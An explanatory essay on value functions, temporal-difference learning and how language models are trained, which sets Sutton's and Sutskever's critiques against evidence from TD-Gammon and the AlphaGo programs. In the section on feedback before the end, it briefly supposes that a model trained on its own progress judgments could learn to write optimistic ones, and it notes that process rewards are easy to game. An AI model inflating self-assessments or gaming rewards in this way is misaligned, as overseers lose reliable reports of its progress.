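# Learning from experience and learning by imitating text: do language models lack a value function?

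## What a value function is and how language models are trained

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A value function is an estimate of how much reward the system can still expect from its current situation. A chess player makes this kind of estimate when judging, partway through a game, that White is winning. Without waiting for the result, the player can use this judgement to choose the next move and, later, to work out which moves were bad.

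Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict human text. In most published recipes, they are then trained on problems with gradable answers, which reinforces whatever led to good grades, usually without a learned value function. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have argued in different ways that this training leaves something missing. Others reply that imitation followed by graded practice is enough, or that the models already have an implicit value function that nobody designed. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using "value function" to mean several different things, so the definitions come first.

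### Reward and value

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the usual formal set-up. A learner, called the agent, interacts with everything outside it, called the environment, in a series of time steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

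The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The return adds up the rewards still to come after step $t$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. In a task that always ends, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

Nobody knows the return in advance, because it depends on luck and on choices the agent has yet to make. Value functions give its average:

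$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from then on. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of the action, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better it is, on average, than acting according to $\pi$ in the same state.

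The $\pi$ matters because a state's value depends on how one acts from that state onward. In the textbook's example, a golfer who uses only a putter needs six strokes to get from the tee into the hole, while a golfer who also has a driver needs fewer. Similarly, a half-finished proof may correctly be valued at 0.9 for a strong mathematician and 0.2 for a weak one.

Reward defines what counts as success, and value predicts how much reward is to come. Sutton and Barto insist that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If its designers also rewarded it for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Designers should use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A footnote in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that the agent's initial policy or initial value function is a better place for knowledge of how to achieve it.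 Pretraining on human text clearly gives a language model an initial policy, but people disagree about whether it also gives the model an initial value function.

A grid world in the same chapter shows how reward and value can differ. An agent moves at random on a five-by-five board, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square earns 10 points but puts the agent next to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. The value of that square is 8.8, less than the immediate reward. Any move from another square earns 5 points and takes the agent to a position from which it can expect to gain more points than it loses, so the value of that square is 5.3. An agent that looked only at the next reward would overestimate the first square and underestimate the second.

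### Dividing up the blame

Values become a teaching signal through the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

This is the change in the prediction from one step to the next, plus any reward that arrived in between. A positive number means things went better than expected.

Suppose a solver tackles a mathematics problem in three steps. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the probability that the final answer will be correct. That probability is 0.5 at the start. It rises to 0.8 when the solver finds a useful substitution, then falls to 0.2 when the solver drops a minus sign. The last step doesn't correct the error, so the answer is wrong and the reward is 0.

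| Step | Value before | Value after | TD error | Signal from the final verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful substitution | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Dropped minus sign | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.2 | 0 (attempt over) | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The last column shows the signal available to a learner that knows only that it failed a problem it gets right half the time. The result was 0.5 worse than its average, so every step is marked down by 0.5, including the good one. The TD errors add up to the same −0.5, which is the difference between the outcome and the initial expectation. So the value function changes how the blame is divided among the steps without changing the total. Researchers call dividing it this way credit assignment.

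Learning from a single verdict on each attempt does work eventually. Over many attempts, useful substitutions will appear more often in successes than in failures, so their average score will be higher. The method is noisy, though, and needs more attempts. TD errors are only as accurate as the values used to compute them. If the solver's value function had stayed at 0.5 throughout, the three errors would have been 0, 0 and −0.5, and the last step would have received all the blame, even though it contributed least to the failure.

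### Waiting for the outcome, or not

Where do the values come from? One way to learn them is to wait. The agent finishes an attempt, looks at the return that actually followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state a little towards it:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. With enough visits to a state, an average of the actual returns converges to the true value. The other way is to replace the unknown return with the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state:

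$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The term in brackets is now the TD error. The agent learns one estimate from another without waiting for the final outcome, which researchers call bootstrapping. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the solver above would raise its estimate for the opening position from 0.5 to 0.53 as soon as it found the substitution. A solver that waited for the outcome would instead lower the estimate to 0.45 after the failure. Both updates are valid, because each is one noisy sample and many such samples move the estimate towards the right answer.

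A solver can learn more from the same experience by bootstrapping. Suppose it tries a new opening once, reaches a familiar position, and then fails. Counting this attempt, it has reached that position twenty times and succeeded fifteen times. The waiting method gives the opening an estimated value of 0, because its only attempt failed. Bootstrapping gives it a value of about 0.75, because it led to a position worth 0.75. The second estimate is more sensible, provided that the familiar position really is the same each time. But if the estimate for the later position is too high, the solver copies that error back to everything that leads there.

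A value function is attractive for long tasks because it can provide feedback before the task ends. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Likewise, a model that finds an approach unpromising after a thousand steps could send that signal back to its original decision to try it.

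### Learning to predict text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the terms used above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are its policy.

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At each position the training program looks up the token that actually came next, $x_t$, and adjusts the model to make it more probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

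$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11.

This looks nothing like reinforcement learning, but one can rewrite it as if it were. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, did so in order to find the reward hidden inside cross-entropy. They treated each token as a complete episode, one action long. Then they rearranged the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model's adjustable numbers (its weights), until it had the form of a reinforcement-learning update:

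$$\nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, r(s_t,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) \,\big], \qquad r(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{if } a = x_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The token that came next in the text earns a reward of one divided by the probability the model gave it, and every other token in the vocabulary earns zero. There is no explicit penalty for wrong tokens, which lose probability only because all the probabilities have to sum to 1.

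The formula is exact, but its "reward" is unusual. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.25 earns a reward of 4, and one to which it gave 0.01 earns 100. The reward measures how unlikely the human author's choice was under the model, rather than how good an outcome is, as an ordinary reward would. Multiplying each reward by the probability of earning it always gives 1, so a value function defined on this reward would equal 1 everywhere and there would be nothing for it to learn. This follows from making each episode one token long. A model might still learn something about how well things are going from the content of the text, since people write a great deal about plans that worked and plans that failed.

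Feedback in pretraining is very dense. It arrives at every token, and in the experiments by Wu and colleagues the pretraining text alone ran to 500 billion tokens. This feedback measures how well the model predicted what somebody wrote, not whether the sentence was true or the plan it described succeeded, so a fallacious proof trains the model in the same way as a sound one. In standard pretraining, the model's predictions also don't affect the text it sees next. If it puts most of its probability on the wrong token at position 50, it still receives the human author's text up to and including position 50 before predicting position 51. This is imitation learning, in the sense of copying recorded behaviour without any signal of how good the behaviour was.

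### Learning from graded answers

In the next stage, the model writes its own text. Developers give it a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and it produces a complete attempt, or rollout, which consists of a long stretch of reasoning followed by an answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the output and compares it with an answer key. The attempt scores 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Developers train the model to raise its average score. They call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

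*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets this out as a decision process with one unusual feature: the transitions contain no chance at all. When the model chooses a token, the next state is the old text with that token on the end. This has a handy consequence. If the values are exact and there is no discounting, the TD error at a token equals the advantage of that token, because there is only one state it could have led to. (The tidiness goes once a model works with tools or with people, since then the environment writes part of the text.)

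Training adjusts the weights in a direction given by

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each token in the attempt becomes more likely if the bracket in front of it is positive and less likely if the bracket is negative. The baseline $b$ is a standard of comparison that reduces the noise without changing what the model learns on average.

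Now the reward is 0 at every token but the last, so the return $G_t$ from every token is the final mark, as *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the baseline is also one number per problem, every token in a ten-thousand-token attempt gets the same feedback. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) usually works this way, with the average mark of several attempts at the same problem as its baseline. Sutskever gave Patel a similar description. The model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it proposes a solution, and the solution's score is then the training signal for every one of them. Until then, there is "no learning at all". He said this was ostensibly how OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason.

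A value function can serve as the baseline here. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) normally trains one alongside the policy, a network known as the critic, which gives each token its own baseline. How much this helps depends on how the method uses it. In the solver example, if the values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 are used only as baselines, the brackets come out as −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, and the useful substitution is still assigned some of the blame for this attempt. It gets its +0.3 only with bootstrapping. PPO has a setting that allows baselines only, bootstrapping, or a mixture of the two.

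Li and colleagues measure the value of a half-written answer fairly directly, without a critic. They stop the text at some point, let the same model continue from there several times independently, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. The success rate estimates $V^\pi$ at that point. In some of their examples the estimate jumped sharply between neighbouring points, so the solver's swing from 0.8 to 0.2 is plausible. The method takes a lot of computation because each point needs a new batch of continuations.

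Pretraining makes an enormous number of small corrections to the model based on what people write, but none based on consequences. Graded practice does use consequences, but it gives each attempt a single score, which doesn't show which steps earned it.

### Verifiers, reward models and judges

Several other methods score a model's work, and people sometimes call some of these value functions. It helps to distinguish scores for a finished answer, scores for a single step, and estimates of the future reward expected under a particular policy.

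The reward comes from a verifier, a program or answer key that marks a finished attempt right or wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the verifier is trustworthy, but that they contain no direct information about which intermediate steps were useful. A value function is most useful on unfinished attempts, such as half a proof, which a verifier cannot mark.

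When there is no answer key, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a finished answer. Like a value function, a reward model is learned and outputs a number, but that number is used as the reward. An inaccurate reward model therefore gives the learner the wrong goal, while an inaccurate value function misleads it about how to reach the goal.

Process reward models are hard to classify. They score the intermediate steps of an attempt, which gives more frequent feedback than scoring only the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues released a set of step-by-step labels called PRM800K and showed that such supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that step scores are harder to collect than answer scores, and easier to game if designers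 specify them badly. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) distinguishes two quite different kinds of process reward model. Some learn from labels for whether a step is correct, while others learn from the expected return after the step, which researchers estimate by sampling continuations.

A score based on correctness and a score based on expected return can disagree about the same line of working. For example, a pointless piece of algebra may be correct but leave the solver less room to finish, while an error that the solver nearly always catches on the next line barely lowers the expected return. Only the second score measures how well the solver is likely to do from that point, which makes it a value function for the policy that wrote the continuations. Once training has changed the policy, the score still describes the old one.

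Finally, developers often use a language model as a judge, prompting it to grade another model's output. Patel suggested to Sutskever that one could call this a value function. That description fits if the judge is asked, halfway through an attempt, whether this particular system is likely to succeed from there. The judge's estimate may be poor, because it usually hasn't been trained on how that system's attempts turn out. When it grades a finished essay, the judge is acting as a reward model instead.

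### Four ways to "have" a value function

Even with all of that cleared away, the claim that a system has (or lacks) a value function can mean four things.

Saying that a language model has a value function can mean that its developers used a critic in training. This sense is the easiest to check, because one only has to read the training recipe. The critic helps shape the policy, but developers can discard it before anyone uses the model. A model trained with a critic, as in PPO, and one trained without, as in GRPO, may therefore work in the same way once deployed.

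Or it can mean that the system uses an estimate while it is running to decide which of several lines to pursue or when to give up on one. This use does not involve learning from the estimate. A chess program that searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches has a value function in this sense. So does a language model with a separate network that ranks its partial answers, even if that network played no part in the model's training.

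A third meaning is that the chance of success can be estimated from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Researchers test for this by training a small network, called a value probe, to make that estimate. If the probe's estimates are accurate, the activations contain the information, but the model's choices may not depend on it.

In the most demanding sense, a value function provides a signal that drives learning for as long as the system is in use. Each TD error changes the policy, so an agent that makes a mistake on Monday behaves differently on Tuesday without a developer retraining it. Language models in ordinary use have fixed weights. A model can notice a dead end, write a note about it and avoid it for the rest of the task, but the note changes only the state and not the policy, so its effect is lost if the text is deleted.

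## The view that text without goals is the wrong starting point

Sutton wants an agent whose value function keeps changing its behaviour for as long as the agent runs. He argued in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that training a network to predict human text is a bad way to start building one.

### No goal, no right answer

A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but Sutton wants an agent to learn what will happen if it does something. He doesn't accept that learning the first also teaches the second. He says a system that mimics people's words is only mimicking things that have models of the world.

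Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a substantive goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive.

Sutton argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth. He therefore objects when researchers say, as many do, that pretraining gives a model a good prior, meaning sensible initial beliefs that later experience can correct. A prior, he says, has to be a belief about something. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can take a person's advice and then check it, whereas text prediction provides nothing to check the advice against.

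Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and gives a probability of 0.7 that the doctor's next word is the name of a certain antibiotic. If seven in ten doctors would write that word, the probability is exactly right, whether or not the drug works. If the model is then rewarded when patients recover, the same 0.7 can serve as a first guess about the best treatment, which the results can confirm or overturn.

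The example supports Sutton about pretraining alone, but it also shows a gap in his argument. The reward doesn't have to exist when the model learns the number, because a later stage of training can supply it. The quality of the prior then depends on how often doctors choose well. Patel defended priors in a similar way, arguing that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

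### Surprise, and the exception for mathematics

Sutton also told Patel that language models aren't surprised by anything and don't change when a person gives an unexpected reply. Patel objected that next-token prediction means predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response.

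This is too strong as a description of pretraining. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of surprise. Much of the text also records the consequences of people's actions, such as replies to questions, error messages from faulty code, and the results of experiments. But during pretraining a model can't take a different action and see what follows.

Sutton is right that a surprise in ordinary use doesn't change a deployed model's weights. Patel pointed out that models do adjust within a single task, for example by abandoning an approach to a mathematics problem halfway through. Sutton didn't count this as the kind of change he meant. But he had accepted a looser definition in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), where a footnote says that a reinforcement-learning algorithm may adapt "by any means", including in-context adaptation to feedback from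 the environment. By that definition, a coding agent that reads a failed test and tries something else is already learning from experience, although it loses the lesson once the text is no longer in its context.

Patel then pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and suggested that a model trained on graded problems has the goal of getting them right. Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. Working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions, he said, is computation, much like standard planning.

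He stated the exception more precisely in 2026, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In Go and mathematics, he said, researchers already know the rules that lead from one state to the next. In mathematics, the proof-checking language Lean supplies them. He added that no system in the field had learned its own model of the world and then planned with it, though he half expected a counterexample. His essay with Silver cites one, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned a model and used it to plan in Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. In the interview, Javed, another former student of Sutton's, immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself.

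Sutton's exception concedes a good deal, because any task that a program can grade, including many software tasks, gives a model a goal in his sense. His objection that models lack a goal therefore applies to pretraining but not to the graded practice that follows it. He can still object that most situations in life have no grader and that human text is the wrong thing to build on.

### An agent in four parts

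Sutton's alternative is an agent with four components: a policy, a value function, perception and a transition model. The agent uses rises and falls in the value function to adjust its policy. Perception builds the agent's representation of where it is now. The transition model predicts the results of the agent's actions, covering both physics and abstract matters such as how to travel from California to Edmonton.

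Patel asked how this could work for someone founding a company, where the payoff might come once in ten years. Sutton said TD learning handles this the same way it handles chess. Taking an opponent's piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Similarly, progress on the company raises the founder's expectation of success, which rewards the steps along the way.

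Suppose the founder hopes to sell the company for a billion dollars and has a 1% chance of doing so, which makes the value $10 million. Signing a large customer raises the chance to 3% and the value to $30 million. The TD error is +$20 million, and the decisions that won the customer get credit years before any sale.

Patel doubted that a signal like this could carry everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton answered that the agent learns from all its data, not only from reward. Most of that knowledge would go into the transition model, which improves whenever the agent does something and sees what happens.

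The source of the founder's 1% and 3% is harder to explain. Even with bootstrapping, the estimates have to be based on some final outcomes, and hardly anyone sells enough companies to learn the estimates from their own experience. Real founders draw on other people's stories, many of them written. An agent without such stories would have to generalise from shorter projects, and Sutton himself told Patel that the field has no good methods for generalising from one state to another.

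### Rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is mostly a programme for building agents that learn over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Its most useful distinction is between rewards based on an expert's advance opinion and rewards that measure consequences. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, while somebody who eats the cake can report how it tasted. An agent that learns only from the expert can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates.

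Silver and Sutton suggest that users could choose which consequences an AI system is rewarded for. A request to get fitter might become a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step count, and the system would correct this formula if the user was later dissatisfied with the results.

The essay also objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward, "side-stepped the need for value functions" by relying on human experts. This is imprecise, because the raters supply rewards rather than values, and PPO normally includes a critic, which is a learned value function. The objection makes more sense if it is about short exchanges, where the reward arrives almost at once and there is little future to predict.

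Silver and Sutton's best argument against relying on human thought is historical. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments, and a system that only imitated people would have kept the way of thinking it learned from them.

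That counts against training by imitation alone. The essay's leading example, AlphaProof, combined imitation with learning from experience. This DeepMind program, which reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

### Why not start from text anyway?

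AlphaProof started with what people have written and then learned from experience, which is close to the approach Patel was defending. Sutton's reply rests on an argument he had published six years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). *The Bitter Lesson* observes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but then plateaus, and general methods that can use more computation overtake it. Sutton gave computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the methods that seem to scale without limit. In Go, he gave part of the credit to programs that learned a value function by playing against themselves.

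Sutton acknowledges that language models fit this history awkwardly, because they use enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computation. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models once the models reach the limits of the data.

When Patel asked why such a system couldn't begin as a language model, Sutton said that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad, but in practice it always had been, because people get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. His answer was therefore a forecast about how researchers behave, based on a handful of cases. It included no technical reason why a network that has learned from text should then learn badly from reward.

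By 2026 Sutton and Javed had softened on this point. Sutton told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that the skilled use of language was perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the system kept learning afterwards. He thought developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the algorithms he and Sutton favour learn how to learn while they learn the content. But he described the result as a new foundation model, so even this plan seems to leave room for text.

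Both men now put more weight on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. No training can therefore prepare a system for everything, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. They use the same argument against synthetic data and simulators, since a simulation is always far smaller than the world.

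Sonya Huang of Sequoia brought up self-driving cars, many of which learned mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep finding and fixing the places where the simulator differed from the road. He would rather have an agent learn and correct its own simulator. This is a good argument for learning after deployment but a much weaker one against pretraining, because an agent that can't know everything in advance may still benefit from knowing a lot.

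### Do people learn by imitating?

Patel defended imitation by arguing that children copy the sounds their parents make and later copy more complicated skills. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to follow. He said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct output, doesn't occur in nature. He considers school a late and peculiar exception that other animals do without.

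Patel then described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how human cultures accumulate skills. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could reason them all out. In Patel's account of Henrich's view, each generation has to copy its elders first and may then make small improvements. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but that imitation was "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning.

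Patel and Sutton agree about the hunters but disagree about how much that example matters. Patel wants to explain what lets people build semiconductors, while Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Part of the argument depends on what counts as an action. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton pointed out that a child who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to work out which muscle movements produce the word. Javed added that nobody else could supply those movements, since every vocal tract is different. That is true of muscle movements, but a language model's actions are tokens. At the level of words, the child has heard the right answer and can repeat it, much as the model can.

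The seal hunters illustrate Sutton's point about priors. They can tell whether a copied technique works, because they either eat or go hungry. They also imitate first and then improve on what they copied through experience, which is the order Patel was defending. Neither man cited an experiment showing how much of human learning depends on imitation and how much on experience.

### What the games showed

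The best evidence for learning without human examples comes from board games. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro built a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that learned by playing against itself. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, a neural network estimated the expected result $Y_t$ of each position, and after every move the program changed the network's weights $w$ by

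$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The first bracket is the TD error. There is no reward until the end of the game, when the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. The sum passes the correction back to earlier positions, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades. The program chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimate.

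The first games were random and could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, experience had made up for the lack of expert examples and hand-made features: a network given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features describing important backgammon concepts. But TD-Gammon clearly surpassed Neurogammon only after Tesauro gave it the same features, so its best results combined human knowledge with self-play.

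TD-Gammon narrowly lost to top players in the matches Tesauro reports, although Sutton told Patel that it beat the world's best. Version 1.0 finished 13 points behind over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Robertie still thought the program would be the favourite in a long session and had found some strategies better than the usual human ones.

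DeepMind's Go programs allow a comparison at a much higher level of play. Early versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

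| Program | Began with human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without lookahead | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, but the two programs differed in more than their use of human data. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as Zero. Master was 1,119 Elo points above Lee, and Zero was another 327 above Master. So more than three-quarters of the gain from Lee to Zero came while the programs still started from human games.

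Even the last 327 points can't be attributed to imitation alone, because Master also used hand-made features and a cruder way of evaluating positions, and Zero used neither. Zero won their match 89 to 11, but Master had beaten top human professionals 60 to 0. Starting with human examples evidently didn't prevent superhuman play, though it may have lowered the limit somewhat.

In a cleaner test, Silver and colleagues trained a network with Zero's architecture only to predict expert moves. It played better than the self-taught network at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training. This is strong evidence against training by imitation alone, but it doesn't test imitation followed by training on reward.

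AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo had waited for final outcomes but that AlphaZero used TD learning. The paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describes something else. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, AlphaZero's training minimised

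$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

Here $v$ is the network's value for a position and $z$ is the final result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). If the network valued a position at 0.6, then once the game had ended in a draw, training pushed that value towards 0, regardless of the value the network gave one move later. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) likewise describes training on game outcomes.

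AlphaZero's value estimates for later positions did affect its policy. Before each move, it searched ahead and averaged the network's values for the positions it reached. The search produced a set of move probabilities, $q_a$, and the network was trained to match them with its own probabilities, $p_a$. Sutton may have had this in mind. It also means that the network learned its policy by a form of imitation, using the results of the program's own search as targets.

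AlphaZero is therefore weaker support for the startup example than Sutton's remark implies. It shows that a learned value function can be extremely useful, but it could wait for the result of each game because games were quick to play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in its first three days of training. An agent running a company can't wait for millions of outcomes, so it would have to depend on bootstrapping, for which TD-Gammon is the better precedent.

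The programs also had each game's exact rules, which they used to look ahead. Without lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points. DeepMind also trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. Sutton told Patel that nobody had been trying to build one agent for all of them, and that a general agent would treat chess as one more situation within a single life. That may be true, but the results in these games don't show it. Silver and Sutton grant that agents of this kind never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality, and that training on human data produced much broader abilities.

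### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed are now trying to make that leap. In 2026 they left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton regards current deep learning as "weak and inefficient" and thinks generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. In the long term, the lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with present technology but might be feasible in five to ten years.

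Oak Lab shares its name with Sutton's proposed design, OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of behaving that achieves some smaller aim. Sutton explained the idea in a May 2026 lecture at MIT, using a video of a baby playing with toys (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The baby notices that a toy makes a sound, sets itself the problem of making the sound again, and finds a way to do it. It can then predict the results of that behavior, which adds to its model of the world. An OaK agent would keep setting itself problems like this in pursuit of reward.

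Sutton told the audience he couldn't show any large-scale examples of OaK. The design needs networks that can keep learning reliably without losing old knowledge or the ability to learn, and he said researchers don't have them yet.

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, in what Fortune (2026) called Europe's largest seed investment ever. According to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver expects that attempts to reach superintelligence through language models will fail. Writing for Sequoia, an investor in the company, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its "superlearner" will use no pretraining or imitation and will discover everything from motor skills to science through its own experience.

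This programme is stricter than the one Silver and Sutton published in 2025, whose main example started from human proofs. It may also conflict with the big world hypothesis. Huang and Lin say that the superlearner will learn in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, it is open to Javed's objection that people have to notice and fix every difference between a simulator and reality.

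## The view that models lack the inner sense of progress that people have

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts text as a starting point. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he thinks models lack a sense of how well they are doing. He argued that people have a very reliable one, which lets them correct themselves without a teacher. He called this sense a value function and said that value functions didn't play a very prominent role in how people were training models at the time.

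### Feedback before the end

Sutskever objects to grading only the finished attempt partly because long attempts use a lot of computing power for a relatively small amount of learning. He gave the example of a model that finds an approach unpromising after a thousand steps. If the full attempt would take 100,000 steps, a value function would correct the model with 99% of them still to go.

A model that concludes that an approach is unpromising has already estimated its value, if only in words. The usual training method doesn't use that judgment to update the model's weights. Developers could try to train the model on its own judgments, but it might learn to write optimistic ones unless they kept checking them against final results.

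Patel raised a difficulty he had seen in DeepSeek's R1 paper. A network may struggle to learn what each half-finished attempt is worth because so many are possible, and in coding a model often has a wrong idea, goes back and changes something. Sutskever answered that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He fully expects developers to use value functions in future, if they don't already. His answer expresses confidence, but only experiments that compare training with and without a value function can show how much computation it saves.

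### The learner driver

Patel asked how a teenager can learn to drive without anything like a verifiable reward. Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function. Learners sense immediately how badly they are driving and how unsure they are, and after ten hours they are "good to go". He considers this sense extremely robust in people, with a few exceptions involving addiction.

Driving is a convenient example because the learner has had so much preparation. Sutskever said that evolution may have given people excellent vision, and that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. A teenager has also spent years watching other people drive, and may use that experience to recognise bad driving. If so, some of the learner's value function comes from observing others, which resembles pretraining more than Sutskever's example suggests.

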